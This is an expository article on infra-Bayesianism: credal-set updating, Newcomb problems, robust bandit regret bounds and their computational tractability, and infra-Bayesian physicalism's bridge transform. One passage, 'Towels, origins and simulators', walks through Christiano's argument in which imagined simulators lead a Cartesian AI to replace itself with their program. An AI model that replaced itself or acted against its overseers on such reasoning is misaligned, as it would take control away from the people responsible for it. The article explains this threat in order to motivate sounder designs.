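Kosoy explains that updating a credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes's rule to each distribution in it, can make an agent abandon its own best plan.

For example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins \$1 if it is yellow. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and wins \$1 if it correctly guesses red or black. If the agent plans before the draw to guess black, it wins with any of the 60 black and yellow balls, so its chance is exactly 2/3. If it plans to guess red, it wins with a red or yellow ball, and its chance could be as low as 1/3. It therefore plans to guess black.

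The agent then hears that the ball isn't yellow. If all 60 uncertain balls were yellow, the chance of black is now 0, while the chance of red is at least 1/3 in every case. An agent that has updated every distribution by Bayes's rule therefore switches to red. It no longer takes into account that when there are few black balls, there are many yellow ones, which would have made it likely to win anyway.

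Kosoy and Appel solve this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is the probability it gave to what actually happened, and the other is the payoff the agent could expect from what didn't happen. If the urn has *k* black balls, the value of guessing black is

$$\frac{k}{90}+\frac{60-k}{90}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The first fraction is the chance of drawing a black ball, and the second is the chance of having won with a yellow one. For red, the sum is 30/90 + (60 − *k*)/90, which falls to 1/3 when *k* is 60. The agent therefore keeps to its plan:

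| | Before the draw | After "not yellow", using Bayes's rule | After "not yellow", using the infra-Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Guess black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Unlike Bayes's rule, this update depends on what the agent wants and on what it would have done if events had turned out differently. The updated objects are more general than credal sets. An agent that uses only credal sets can avoid the problem by choosing a complete plan in advance and following it without updating.

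### Environments that predict the agent

An agent can't exactly model something that can predict it, for the same reason that two programs that read each other's code can't both predict each other in Matching Pennies. Kosoy therefore regards predictors as a special case of non-realizability.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another one containing \$1,000. A very reliable predictor called Omega has already put \$1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one. Otherwise the closed box is empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the agent's choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Agents that follow this advice leave with \$1,000, and those that take one box leave with \$1 million.

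An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that does not specify what Omega predicts but rules out a wrong prediction. The hypothesis assigns an empty set of distributions to whatever follows a wrong prediction. By convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so a wrong prediction is never the worst case.

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
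| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | Impossible | \$1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Impossible | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It never sees Omega make a mistake, so this hypothesis fits all its experience. If the agent plays the game repeatedly and has the hypothesis in its prior, it can learn to take one box.

The update rule matters in a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it pays the agent \$1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth \$499,950 on average. After the coin lands on heads, an agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay. An infra-Bayesian agent still takes the tails branch into account, so it pays.

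Updateless decision theory (UDT) also recommends this. Kosoy believes that infra-Bayesianism gives UDT the formal specification it had lacked, at least for a large class of problems.

The method fails when the closed box is transparent and Omega fills it only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing a full box, would take that box alone. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves the box empty, and the agent can't prove the prediction wrong because it never sees a full box. The hypothesis therefore can't rule this case out. In the worst case the agent gets only the \$1,000, so it has no reason to prefer a policy of taking one box.

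This problem violates a condition that Kosoy and Appel call *pseudocausality*, which requires that what happens to the agent not depend on what it would do in situations that have probability zero. A little noise is enough to satisfy the condition. If the box is full 1% of the time regardless of the prediction, the agent has some chance of proving a wrong prediction wrong, so the worst case no longer includes a wrong prediction. The agent can create the noise itself by occasionally acting at random. Kosoy finds this a little hacky but notes that learning algorithms often need some randomness anyway. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* works through these problems and states a theorem on what the agent can achieve when pseudocausality holds. Kosoy and Appel now recommend this newer introduction over their own.

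The same approach works for ordinary opponents. Agents with reflective oracles can model each other only if they share an oracle, which Kosoy considers a strange assumption. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave its opponent's strategy unspecified. In Matching Pennies, it can flip a coin to choose heads or tails and win half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the opponent can't foresee the flips. For zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this guarantee is the best possible. In 2021 Kosoy had only conjectures about games in which players can gain by cooperating.

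### Is the worst case too cautious?

An agent that always prepares for the worst may miss good opportunities. If arm A actually pays with probability 0.6, an agent that pulls B 1,000 times earns about \$450, when it could have earned about \$600 by pulling A.

However, the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and it can have narrower hypotheses. Suppose it adds a second hypothesis, under which A pays with probability between 0.55 and 0.6, and gives each hypothesis a weight of 1/2. Arm A is now worth ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.475, so the agent tries it. The agent keeps pulling A if it pays out about 58% of the time. If A pays out only about 42% of the time, the narrow hypothesis becomes less and less plausible and the agent goes back to B.

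The theory's standard of success makes this more precise. *Regret* is the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the regret of a policy π under a hypothesis *M* over *T* rounds as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta}\Big(T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big)$$

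Here $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case expected reward of action *a* under *M*, and $r_t$ is the reward in round *t*. The outer maximum is over every environment θ consistent with *M*, including those that react to the agent's past behavior.

Over 1,000 pulls, the agent could guarantee itself \$450 under the wide hypothesis and \$550 under the narrow one. If A always pays with probability 0.6, both hypotheses are true, and an agent with low regret for both has to earn at least about \$550. Adding the hypothesis that A pays with probability exactly 0.6 would raise the target to \$600. Appel and Kosoy note that, in general, an agent with low regret for all its hypotheses does at least about as well as the most favorable true one guarantees.

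This answers the objection when the agent has a true narrow hypothesis. Otherwise the agent stays cautious and may miss gains that a less careful agent would get by a lucky guess. The agent also has to explore. If the narrow hypothesis had a weight of only 0.2, A would be worth 0.43, and an agent that thought only about the next pull would never try A.

Many researchers measure regret against the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy measure it against the guaranteed reward because the hindsight standard is stricter and can be impossible to meet. In some environments that change state over an episode, regret measured in hindsight grows exponentially with the episode's length.

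### Robust bandits

These definitions are useful only if an agent can achieve low regret. Researchers usually start with *bandit* problems, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions, or *arms*. In a *robust* (or *imprecise*) bandit, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. Whenever the agent pulls an arm, an adversary can choose any distribution in that arm's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution.

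*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that sets the timing of traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighborhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. Their total number of trips has a fixed but unknown average, while the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights. If the average total is 0.8 of the roads' capacity, the drivers might split 0.7 to 0.1 one day and 0.2 to 0.6 the next. The algorithm can learn the average total but has to choose timings that work for any split.

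The two classical theories don't cover this case. *Stochastic* bandit theory assumes that each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. *Adversarial* bandit theory lets rewards change arbitrarily, but it requires either a limited number of arms or rewards that depend on the arm in a regular way. The rewards here may not be regular, because drivers might suddenly change their route once a red light lasts longer than they will tolerate.

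Kosoy proves a regret bound under four assumptions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each arm.
- The restrictions are linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.8".
- Small changes in the outcome cause only limited changes in the reward, and the reward for an average of several outcomes is never more than the average of their rewards.
- A finite list of numbers describes each hypothesis, and the equations depend linearly on those numbers.

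The algorithm combines optimism with pessimism. From the hypotheses that still fit the data, it picks the one that guarantees the highest reward and pulls that hypothesis's best arm. It keeps pulling the arm until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses, and then it picks again. If the guarantee was real, the agent is already earning it. If not, the agent finds out. After *N* rounds the expected regret is at most

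$$\tilde{O}\big(R\,S^{-1}D_Z^2D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N}+D_Z^2C\big)$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of equations, and *C* is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. *R* depends on how the hypotheses are scaled. Because regret grows with the square root of *N*, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero and is about ten times smaller after a million rounds than after ten thousand.

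*S* measures the angle at which the equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis restricts the average outcome to a line. If the line only touches the edge, it allows a single point. If it moves inward by 0.005, it allows a segment about 0.2 long. A tiny error in the line's position can therefore cause a large error in the estimated worst case. Kosoy's thesis, also titled *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gives examples in which no useful bound is possible without *R* or *S*.

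The theorem doesn't directly cover the two-armed slot machine, because "between 0.4 and 0.6" is an inequality. With only two arms, algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve low regret. Kosoy reports that simple examples often have poor regret bounds when the hypotheses are inequalities about the average reward. These poor bounds weaken the reply about caution, since an agent can use a narrow hypothesis only if it can learn whether it is true.

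### Which problems are learnable?

Appel and Kosoy wanted a general test of whether low regret is possible. One agent they had in mind is a household robot. It may be able to use ordinary probabilities to predict how objects move, but it needs sets of probabilities for people, who may react to its past actions.

Their test builds on the *decision-estimation coefficient*, a quantity that Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Roughly, it measures how much reward an agent might be losing without receiving evidence of its mistake. In Appel and Kosoy's version, it is

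$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H},\overline{M})=\min_p\max_\mu\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max f^M-f^{\overline{M}}(a)\big]\;\Big|\;\mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\overline{M}(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

$\overline M$ is the agent's current estimate of the world, and *p* is the probability distribution from which it draws its action *a*. μ assigns weights, which may add up to less than 1, to the hypotheses *M* in the set $\mathcal{H}$. The difference in the first brackets is the reward the agent would lose if *M* were true. The condition after the bar limits μ to hypotheses that the agent's actions can barely distinguish from its estimate.

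The distance *D* depends on the direction in which it is measured. If the agent estimates that an arm pays with probability 0.5, the distance from that estimate to the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.6" is zero, because the estimate lies inside the range. The distance from the hypothesis to the estimate is positive, because the range includes values other than 0.5.

Appel and Kosoy call a problem *learnable* if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than $T^p$ for some *p* below 1. They prove that if the agent has a good enough method of estimation, a problem is learnable when the coefficient's largest value over all estimates shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can learn the problem. The test doesn't determine exactly how fast the best achievable regret grows. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$,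 that regret could be anywhere between about $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{3/4}$.

The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market, an idea based partly on Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical induction. Every hypothesis has a bettor with some money, and the market's odds are the agent's forecast. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor makes a reliable profit whenever the forecast falls outside the hypothesis's range. Since no bettor can have more than the total wealth, the forecasts can't keep falling outside that range. With 1,000 hypotheses, their total error (the sum of squared distances from the range) stays below about 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

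An additional bettor profits when the forecast reward is higher than the reward the agent receives. Suppose an arm always gives a reward of 0.8, and the true hypothesis is that the reward is at least 0.7. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with that hypothesis, so the other bettors might never correct it.

For robust linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy reduce the regret bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from quadratic to linear. They also study problems with episodes of *H* steps, *S* states, and *A* actions in each state. Over *T* episodes, the regret is at most $\tilde{O}(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$, while the best earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$. Neither improvement comes with an algorithm that runs in reasonable time.

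*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) applied set-valued hypotheses to pure prediction. The learner may name several possible labels. Its prediction counts as correct if the actual label is among them and the true hypothesis allows all of them. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a cloudy morning leads to rain or sun. Then "rain or sun" is always correct, "rain or snow" is always a mistake, and "sun" is a mistake if it rains.

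Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes the best learner makes in *N* rounds either stays constant, grows like $\sqrt{N}$ or grows like *N*. Over a million rounds, growth like $\sqrt{N}$ means roughly on the order of a thousand mistakes, and growth like *N* means mistakes on a constant fraction of all predictions. Which case applies depends on the hypothesis class's Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how many mistakes an opponent can force on an ordinary learner, and on a new version of that dimension for ambiguous predictions. The number of mistakes stays constant if both dimensions are finite, grows like $\sqrt{N}$ if only the new one is infinite, and grows like *N* if both are infinite.

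### Learning in a reasonable amount of time

In the post *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy described the earlier bandit work as a test of whether infra-Bayesian agents need impossible amounts of data, and in that work they did not. No efficient algorithm was known yet, and Kosoy thought this was probably because nobody had got around to finding one. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* gave one for a special case and showed that several closely related cases are much harder.

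In the special case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere, and the reward is linear. Every hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome, and the solutions to these equations must stay at least a fixed distance from being tangent to the outcome ball.

Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simple algorithm that works in blocks of *n* rounds:

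1. The algorithm keeps an *ellipsoid*, a stretched ball that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it currently considers possible.
2. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, the algorithm pulls that arm. Otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest guaranteed reward according to the ellipsoid.
3. It pulls the same arm for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

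Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log *n* of them. A block that causes an enlargement may add up to about *n* to the regret. In every other block, the agent earns nearly the reward it expected, so the block adds only about $\sqrt n$. Over *T* rounds, the total regret is roughly $n+T/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms. With the best choice of *n*, this grows like $T^{2/3}$.

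A better version ends a block as soon as the average outcome is clearly inconsistent with the ellipsoid. This reduces the regret to about $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit was already known. Kosoy and Pathak proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to $\sqrt T$.

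The running time of this algorithm is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. Small changes to the problem can make that impossible, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false:

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Yes, by treating each corner as a separate arm |
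| Ball | Simplex | Linear | No (NP-hard) |
| Shape with many flat faces | Ball | Linear | No (NP-hard) |
| Ball | Ball | Multiply arm, outcome and unknown parameters together | No (NP-hard) |

A simplex is a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions. Its points represent all the ways to divide a probability of 1 among a finite list of possibilities. The hard case, where the outcomes form a simplex, therefore covers problems in which exactly one of several things happens, such as a patient having or not having certain symptoms. Many realistic problems have that form, which limits the positive result considerably. However, NP-hardness applies to the worst problems in a class, and some problems with extra structure may still be easy.

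In all three hard cases, *planning* is hard too, since even an agent that knew the true hypothesis couldn't efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast method for planning would not be enough. They leave open what additional help would make learning efficient, and whether their techniques extend to the problems with states that Appel and Kosoy studied.

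### From bandits to the physical world

A bandit problem is much simpler than the situation of a physical agent. Every round offers the same arms, whichever arm the agent pulled before, whereas a robot that drops an anvil on itself may be unable to act again. Appel and Kosoy's episodic problems have states that change, but each episode starts from the beginning. Kosoy acknowledges that guarantees in learning theory usually assume that the agent can't do itself irreversible harm.

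Gelb describes a more general model, in which the state carries over from one step to the next and a credal set governs each change of state. It lets an agent use a coarse description of the world and still have guarantees about the detailed one. For example, a robot might cross a hallway safely with probability 0.9 when the floor is dry and 0.7 when it is wet. A model that doesn't distinguish wet floors from dry ones can put the probability of a safe crossing between 0.7 and 0.9. Such a model can be much smaller than the world and still be true, which is what Emmy needed.

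But the agent in all these models still chooses an action, receives an observation and calculates a reward from the two, so it has most of the problems AIXI would have as a physical machine. A hypothesis can leave open what happens after someone damages the robot, but it can't express that the damage would change how the robot chooses. The theory also leaves out the physical effects of computing, and it can represent a goal such as making diamonds only in terms of actions and observations.

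Kosoy said in the 2021 interview that human values might not be expressible in terms of a person's inputs and outputs, and that she planned to use infra-Bayesianism to understand embedded agents. Later that year, she and Appel used sets of distributions to build a theory in which hypotheses are about physics and computations instead of actions and observations.

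## 2021: Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the bridge transform

In November 2021, Kosoy and Appel published *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the only one of the main proposals whose inventors explicitly called it a theory of naturalized induction. The agent starts with a description of the whole universe that gives the agent no special place. It then searches that description for instances of its own program running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the program receives there. Kosoy and Appel meant this search to replace bridge rules, which Bensinger had kept reluctantly.

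### The cost of a bridge rule

A Cartesian agent can predict its camera's pixels only if it has the laws of physics and a bridge rule that specifies where the camera is among the quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do.

If so, the true hypothesis isn't simple, and an agent no longer has a reason to prefer simple hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) makes this point by comparing AIXI with science. Physicists call a theory elegant because its equations for particles or fields are simple. AIXI's prior instead measures the simplicity of equations for the colors at each point of a person's retina, which would be extremely complicated. Kosoy and Appel add that a bridge rule for a robot's computer is about as long as one for a random clump of dust in outer space. Before it has any data, a Cartesian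 agent therefore considers itself about equally likely to be the computer or the dust.

An obvious objection is that a bridge rule can't take many bits, and that a Solomonoff predictor would learn it quickly. By Solomonoff's theorem, a 1,000-bit bridge rule raises the limit on the predictor's total squared error by only about 347, however long the predictor runs.

Kosoy and Appel reply that each extra bit can delay learning much more in practical algorithms. In one known bound for Thompson sampling in bandit problems, the time needed to reach a given level of regret grows with the square of the prior's entropy, so doubling the number of bits quadruples the time. The delay can be even longer when an agent has to act. Suppose an agent earns a reward only by typing the right 20-bit password. The password adds just 20 bits to the description of the world, but the agent will need about half a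 million attempts on average. They also argue that even Solomonoff's predictor may be slow to choose among the last few hypotheses, which all predict well, and that a rare mistake can still be serious.

The password example shows that a short description can take a very long time to learn, but it doesn't show that bridge rules are like passwords. A robot gets far more feedback about its camera than someone gets from guessing a password. Kosoy and Appel's other arguments don't depend on how fast the agent learns.

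### Towels, origins and simulators

Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, and every pixel turns black. The robot might consider the hypothesis that the usual laws of physics hold until all its pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant (a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) doubles. A scientist would dismiss this at once. But "all pixels are black" is a very simple event in the robot's data, so a Cartesian agent needs few extra bits to describe the exception. If it needs 10 bits, the strange hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the normal one's weight. Both hypotheses fit everything the robot saw before the towel landed, so no earlier evidence can reduce that ratio.

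The exception is very complicated in physical terms, because the laws of nature would have to single out one particular camera. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) calls this the problem of privilege and describes it as the theory's main motivation.

Cartesian agents also can't reason about their own origins. The theory of evolution explains why people exist, which counts in its favor, and people can then use it to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent, by contrast, defines every hypothesis in terms of its own actions and observations. Its existence is built into the formalism, so no theory can gain credit for explaining it.

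The last argument is the strangest. It comes from Paul Christiano, and Kosoy admitted in the AXRP interview that it sounds absurd at first, although she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. Imagine that intelligent beings in another universe want to influence ours and know that we are building a powerful Cartesian AI. They could do so as follows:

1. They simulate the AI's observations and write the results somewhere that is easy to describe in their physics, such as the spins of certain particles.
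2. The AI compares two explanations of its data. In one, it is in our universe and needs a long bridge rule. In the other, it is in the simulation and needs a short one.
3. If the simulation saves 100 bits, the AI considers it about 10³⁰ times as likely.
4. At a moment the simulators choose, their simulation departs from our world. In it, something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a program of their design, and something terrible happens if it doesn't.
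5. The AI replaces itself. The prediction then turns out to be false, but the new program is already running.

The simulators don't have to exist for this to work, since the AI only has to believe in them. But it must work out in some detail what such beings would want, which is far beyond any simple learner, so the argument applies to the ideal agent that AIXI represents. Whoever can offer such an agent a shorter bridge rule gains a great deal of control over its beliefs.

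### Programs and physical states

Infra-Bayesian physicalism describes the world in two parts. One is a finite set *R* of programs, each of which outputs a symbol from a finite alphabet Σ. A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program, and Γ is the set of all of them:

$$\Gamma=\Sigma^{R}$$

Two programs that each output one bit give four computational universes. Only one is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which, and this is how the theory represents logical uncertainty. Some programs never halt and so have no output. Kosoy explained that the theory can assign them one anyway, because no observation could contradict the assigned output.

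The other part is a set Φ of physical states, each of which is a possible history of the entire universe. Every hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe the universe as atoms and another as quantum fields.

A *physicalist hypothesis* Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. As in the rest of infra-Bayesianism, this belief is a set of distributions, and the agent judges by the worst case among them. Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of rewards here, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1, and lowering the probabilities of any distribution in the set gives another distribution in the set.

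The two parts of the belief are usually connected. If someone runs a program on a laptop, the number on the screen is a fact about physics that has to match the program's output. The theory uses such connections to work out which programs the universe runs.

### The bridge transform

Kosoy's informal answer is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when a certain one-bit program outputs 1. The lamp would be off if the output were 0, so something in the universe must be running the program. If the lamp would be on regardless of the output, it provides no evidence that anything runs the program.

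The *bridge transform* makes this precise. It adds a third item to the hypothesis, a set α of the computational universes consistent with what can be learned about computations from the physical world. The universe runs a program if the program's output is the same in every member of α, and doesn't run it if every possible output still occurs in some member. For example, if 7 × 9 is 63 in some members of α and 42 in others, then nobody has ever entered 7 × 9 in a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

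The bridge transform Br(Θ) of a hypothesis Θ is the set of all distributions θ over triples (*y*, α, *x*) that satisfy two conditions. Here *y* is the true computational universe and *x* is the physical state.

$$\operatorname{supp}\theta\subseteq \mathrm{el}_\Gamma\times\Phi,\qquad \mathrm{el}_\Gamma=\{(y,\alpha): y\in\alpha\}$$

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}_\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s\times \mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma\times\Phi})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta\quad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

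The first line requires that *y* always belong to α, since the physical world can't rule out the truth. The second line is easiest to read from right to left, as a series of operations on θ:

1. Choose any rule *s* that replaces each computational universe with another (or with itself). Apply it to *y*, and leave α and *x* alone.
2. The symbol χ deletes every case in which the new *y* is not in α.
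3. The symbol pr drops α, which leaves a distribution over programs' outputs and physical states.
4. The result must be one of the distributions in the original hypothesis Θ.

So if α contains several computational universes, exchanging one for another without changing anything physical must give a situation that the hypothesis still allows.

In the lamp example, suppose the program outputs 1 and the lamp is on. There are two candidates for α:

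| Candidate | After changing the output to 0 | If the lamp follows the program | If the lamp is always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = {1}: the program runs | Nothing remains, because 0 is not in α | Allowed | Allowed |
| α = {0, 1}: the program doesn't run | Output 0, lamp on | Ruled out | Allowed |

If the lamp follows the program, only the first row survives, so the program must be running. If the lamp is always on, both rows survive. The transform can therefore prove that a program is running, but not that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the universe might always reveal some small process that depends on the program. They prove that a program that runs under one description of the physical world also runs under any more detailed description of it. They also prove that the extra detail reveals no new computations if it depends on programs only through what the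 coarse description already contained.

### Working out the probability that a program runs

Physical evidence for a computation can also be partial. Suppose the program's output changes only the chance that the lamp is on:

| | Output 0 | Output 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lamp off | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

If the universe doesn't run the program, the lamp can't depend on its output. The probability of "not run, lamp on" must therefore fit into both columns, so it can't be more than 0.2. The limit for "not run, lamp off" is 0.1, so the probability that the program isn't run is at most 0.3.

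The other 0.7 is the cases where the lamp reveals the output. If the output is 0, removing the shared part from the first column leaves 0.7 for "on" and nothing for "off". If the output is 1, it leaves nothing for "on" and 0.7 for "off".

Kosoy and Appel prove this in general for a single one-bit program. Let φ(0) and φ(1) be the distributions over physical states that follow from each output, and suppose the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. The highest probability that the program isn't run is then

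$$1-d_{TV}(\varphi(0),\varphi(1)),\qquad d_{TV}(\varphi(0),\varphi(1))=\tfrac12\sum_{x\in\Phi}|\varphi(0)(x)-\varphi(1)(x)|$$

$d_{TV}$ is the *total variation distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here it is ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7, which again gives a limit of 0.3. The limit is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never overlap.

An agent has to apply the transform to each hypothesis before averaging them. Suppose that under one hypothesis the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, and under another it is on exactly when the output is 0. The program runs under both hypotheses. But if the agent first mixed them equally, the lamp would be on half the time whatever the output was, and the evidence that the program runs would be lost. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis, drop its physical states, and average what remains. Once the physical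 states are dropped, every hypothesis is about the same set of computations, even if one described atoms and another described quantum fields.

### Why a single distribution is not enough

The transform needs sets of distributions. Suppose the lamp is always on, and an ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probability 0.5 to each output of the program. Nothing in the world depends on the program, so α = {0, 1} should pass the test. But changing every output to 0 gives "output 0, lamp on" probability 1, while the agent's belief gives it exactly 0.5, so the candidate fails. The only complete distribution that passes has the program running.

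The same happens with every other program, so on a Bayesian hypothesis the universe runs nearly all of them. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this if its hypothesis contains every possible distribution over the program's output, because the changed version is then another member of the set. The question of whether the universe runs a program is meaningful only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

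The agent needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own behavior. To evaluate a policy, it keeps only the cases in which its program follows that policy. If a Bayesian agent thought it had a 1% chance of following some policy, it would keep only 1% of its total probability. The missing 99% would contribute zero loss, so unlikely policies would look excellent.

### How the agent finds itself

A physicalist agent knows its own source code *G*, a program that takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. It can get this knowledge through *quining*, a standard technique that lets a program reproduce its own code.

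Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines that *G*, given a red room as input, outputs "raise the left hand", and then that *G* outputs "raise the right hand" instead. If the physical universe would differ between these cases under that hypothesis, then the universe runs *G* on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent sees a red room. This comparison replaces a bridge rule, so the hypothesis contains only physics and computations and needs no added description of the camera.

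The agent never updates in the usual sense, since it chooses a policy for all possible histories in advance. Its observations still matter, because when it decides what to do after seeing a red room, only hypotheses under which *G* might receive that input affect the decision.

Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a law that changes the fine-structure constant whenever the agent sees only black pixels is extremely unlikely, because a hypothesis containing it would have to identify the agent in terms of physics or computation. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this takes about as many bits as the agent's source code, whereas a Cartesian agent might need 10.

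Infra-Bayesian physicalism can also represent the anvil problem, which AIXI could not. It treats the robot's hardware as an ordinary part of the universe, so a hypothesis can describe an anvil that crushes the robot's processor, after which the universe does not run *G* on later inputs. The agent can still be damaged, however, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that formal guarantees about learning will need assumptions, such as that nothing has corrupted the agent's memory.

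Oesterheld had doubted that there is an objective fact about whether a physical process implements an algorithm. The bridge transform gives a definite answer, but only relative to a hypothesis. If a hypothesis assumes some fact about a program's output, that fact always counts as physically present, which makes the answer seem subjective. Kosoy and Appel reply that once an agent has learned the hypothesis, the fact is physically recorded in the agent. They suggest that rational agents might therefore come to agree about which programs are running, but they had not proved this.

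### Copies and origins

A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many. If it contains none, the agent's policy makes no difference under that hypothesis, so the agent can ignore it. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the universe runs *G* with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. If the stakes are otherwise equal, the first has nine times as much influence on the agent's choice. A theory like evolution, which makes the agent's existence likely, therefore gains influence, as it should.

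The number of copies with the same history doesn't matter. The universe either runs *G* on a given input or doesn't, and 80 computers running it count the same as one. Kosoy argued in the AXRP interview that no sensible count exists. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies of an AI, and perhaps they still do if the servers are side by side. But a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, or just have thicker wires, and it is unclear when two copies become one.

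Copies with different histories do count separately. If the universe runs *G* both on a red room and on a green room, the agent exists in two branches. A hypothesis in which *every* possible history occurs would seem to explain any observation, but it usually has little influence on the agent's choices, because everything happens whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel mention an exception, which they consider contrived, for agents that care only about their own actions and not about what they observe.

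Simulators in other universes can still try to deceive a physicalist agent, but they lose their enormous advantage because the true hypothesis no longer incurs a complexity penalty for a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel hope that an algorithm that acts only when its plausible hypotheses agree could deal with the remaining threat, but this has not been proved either.

### Fair counterfactuals

To compare policies, the agent considers what would happen if *G* followed each of them. *G* is a fixed program, but the agent doesn't know every program's output, so it considers some computational universes in which *G* acts differently. This is the theory's answer to Soares's question of how a deterministic agent could do something else.

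The simplest approach is to require *G* to follow the policy π on every possible history. But a simulator could run *G* with false memories, such as the memory of having lived through a war. If the agent is responsible for what it does in that simulation, it has to choose its actions for cases where its memories are false as well as cases where they are true. It could then never rely on its memory, and it couldn't learn.

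Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible only for histories that really happened to it. For a computational universe *y* and a set α, these are the histories $H_{y,\alpha}$ that meet two conditions:

- At every earlier point in the history, the universe ran *G*, and *G* chose the action that the history records. In symbols, if the agent took action *a* after an earlier history *g*, then *G* outputs *a* on *g* in every member of α.
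- The history is possible given *y*. The agent may have an ordinary computer on which it can run programs, and this condition requires that the computer has always shown it the correct outputs.

A policy's *fair counterfactual* then consists of the cases

$$C^{\pi}_{\mathrm{fair}}=\{(y,\alpha)\in \mathrm{el}_\Gamma : G_y(h)=\pi(h)\ \text{for all } h\in H_{y,\alpha}\}$$

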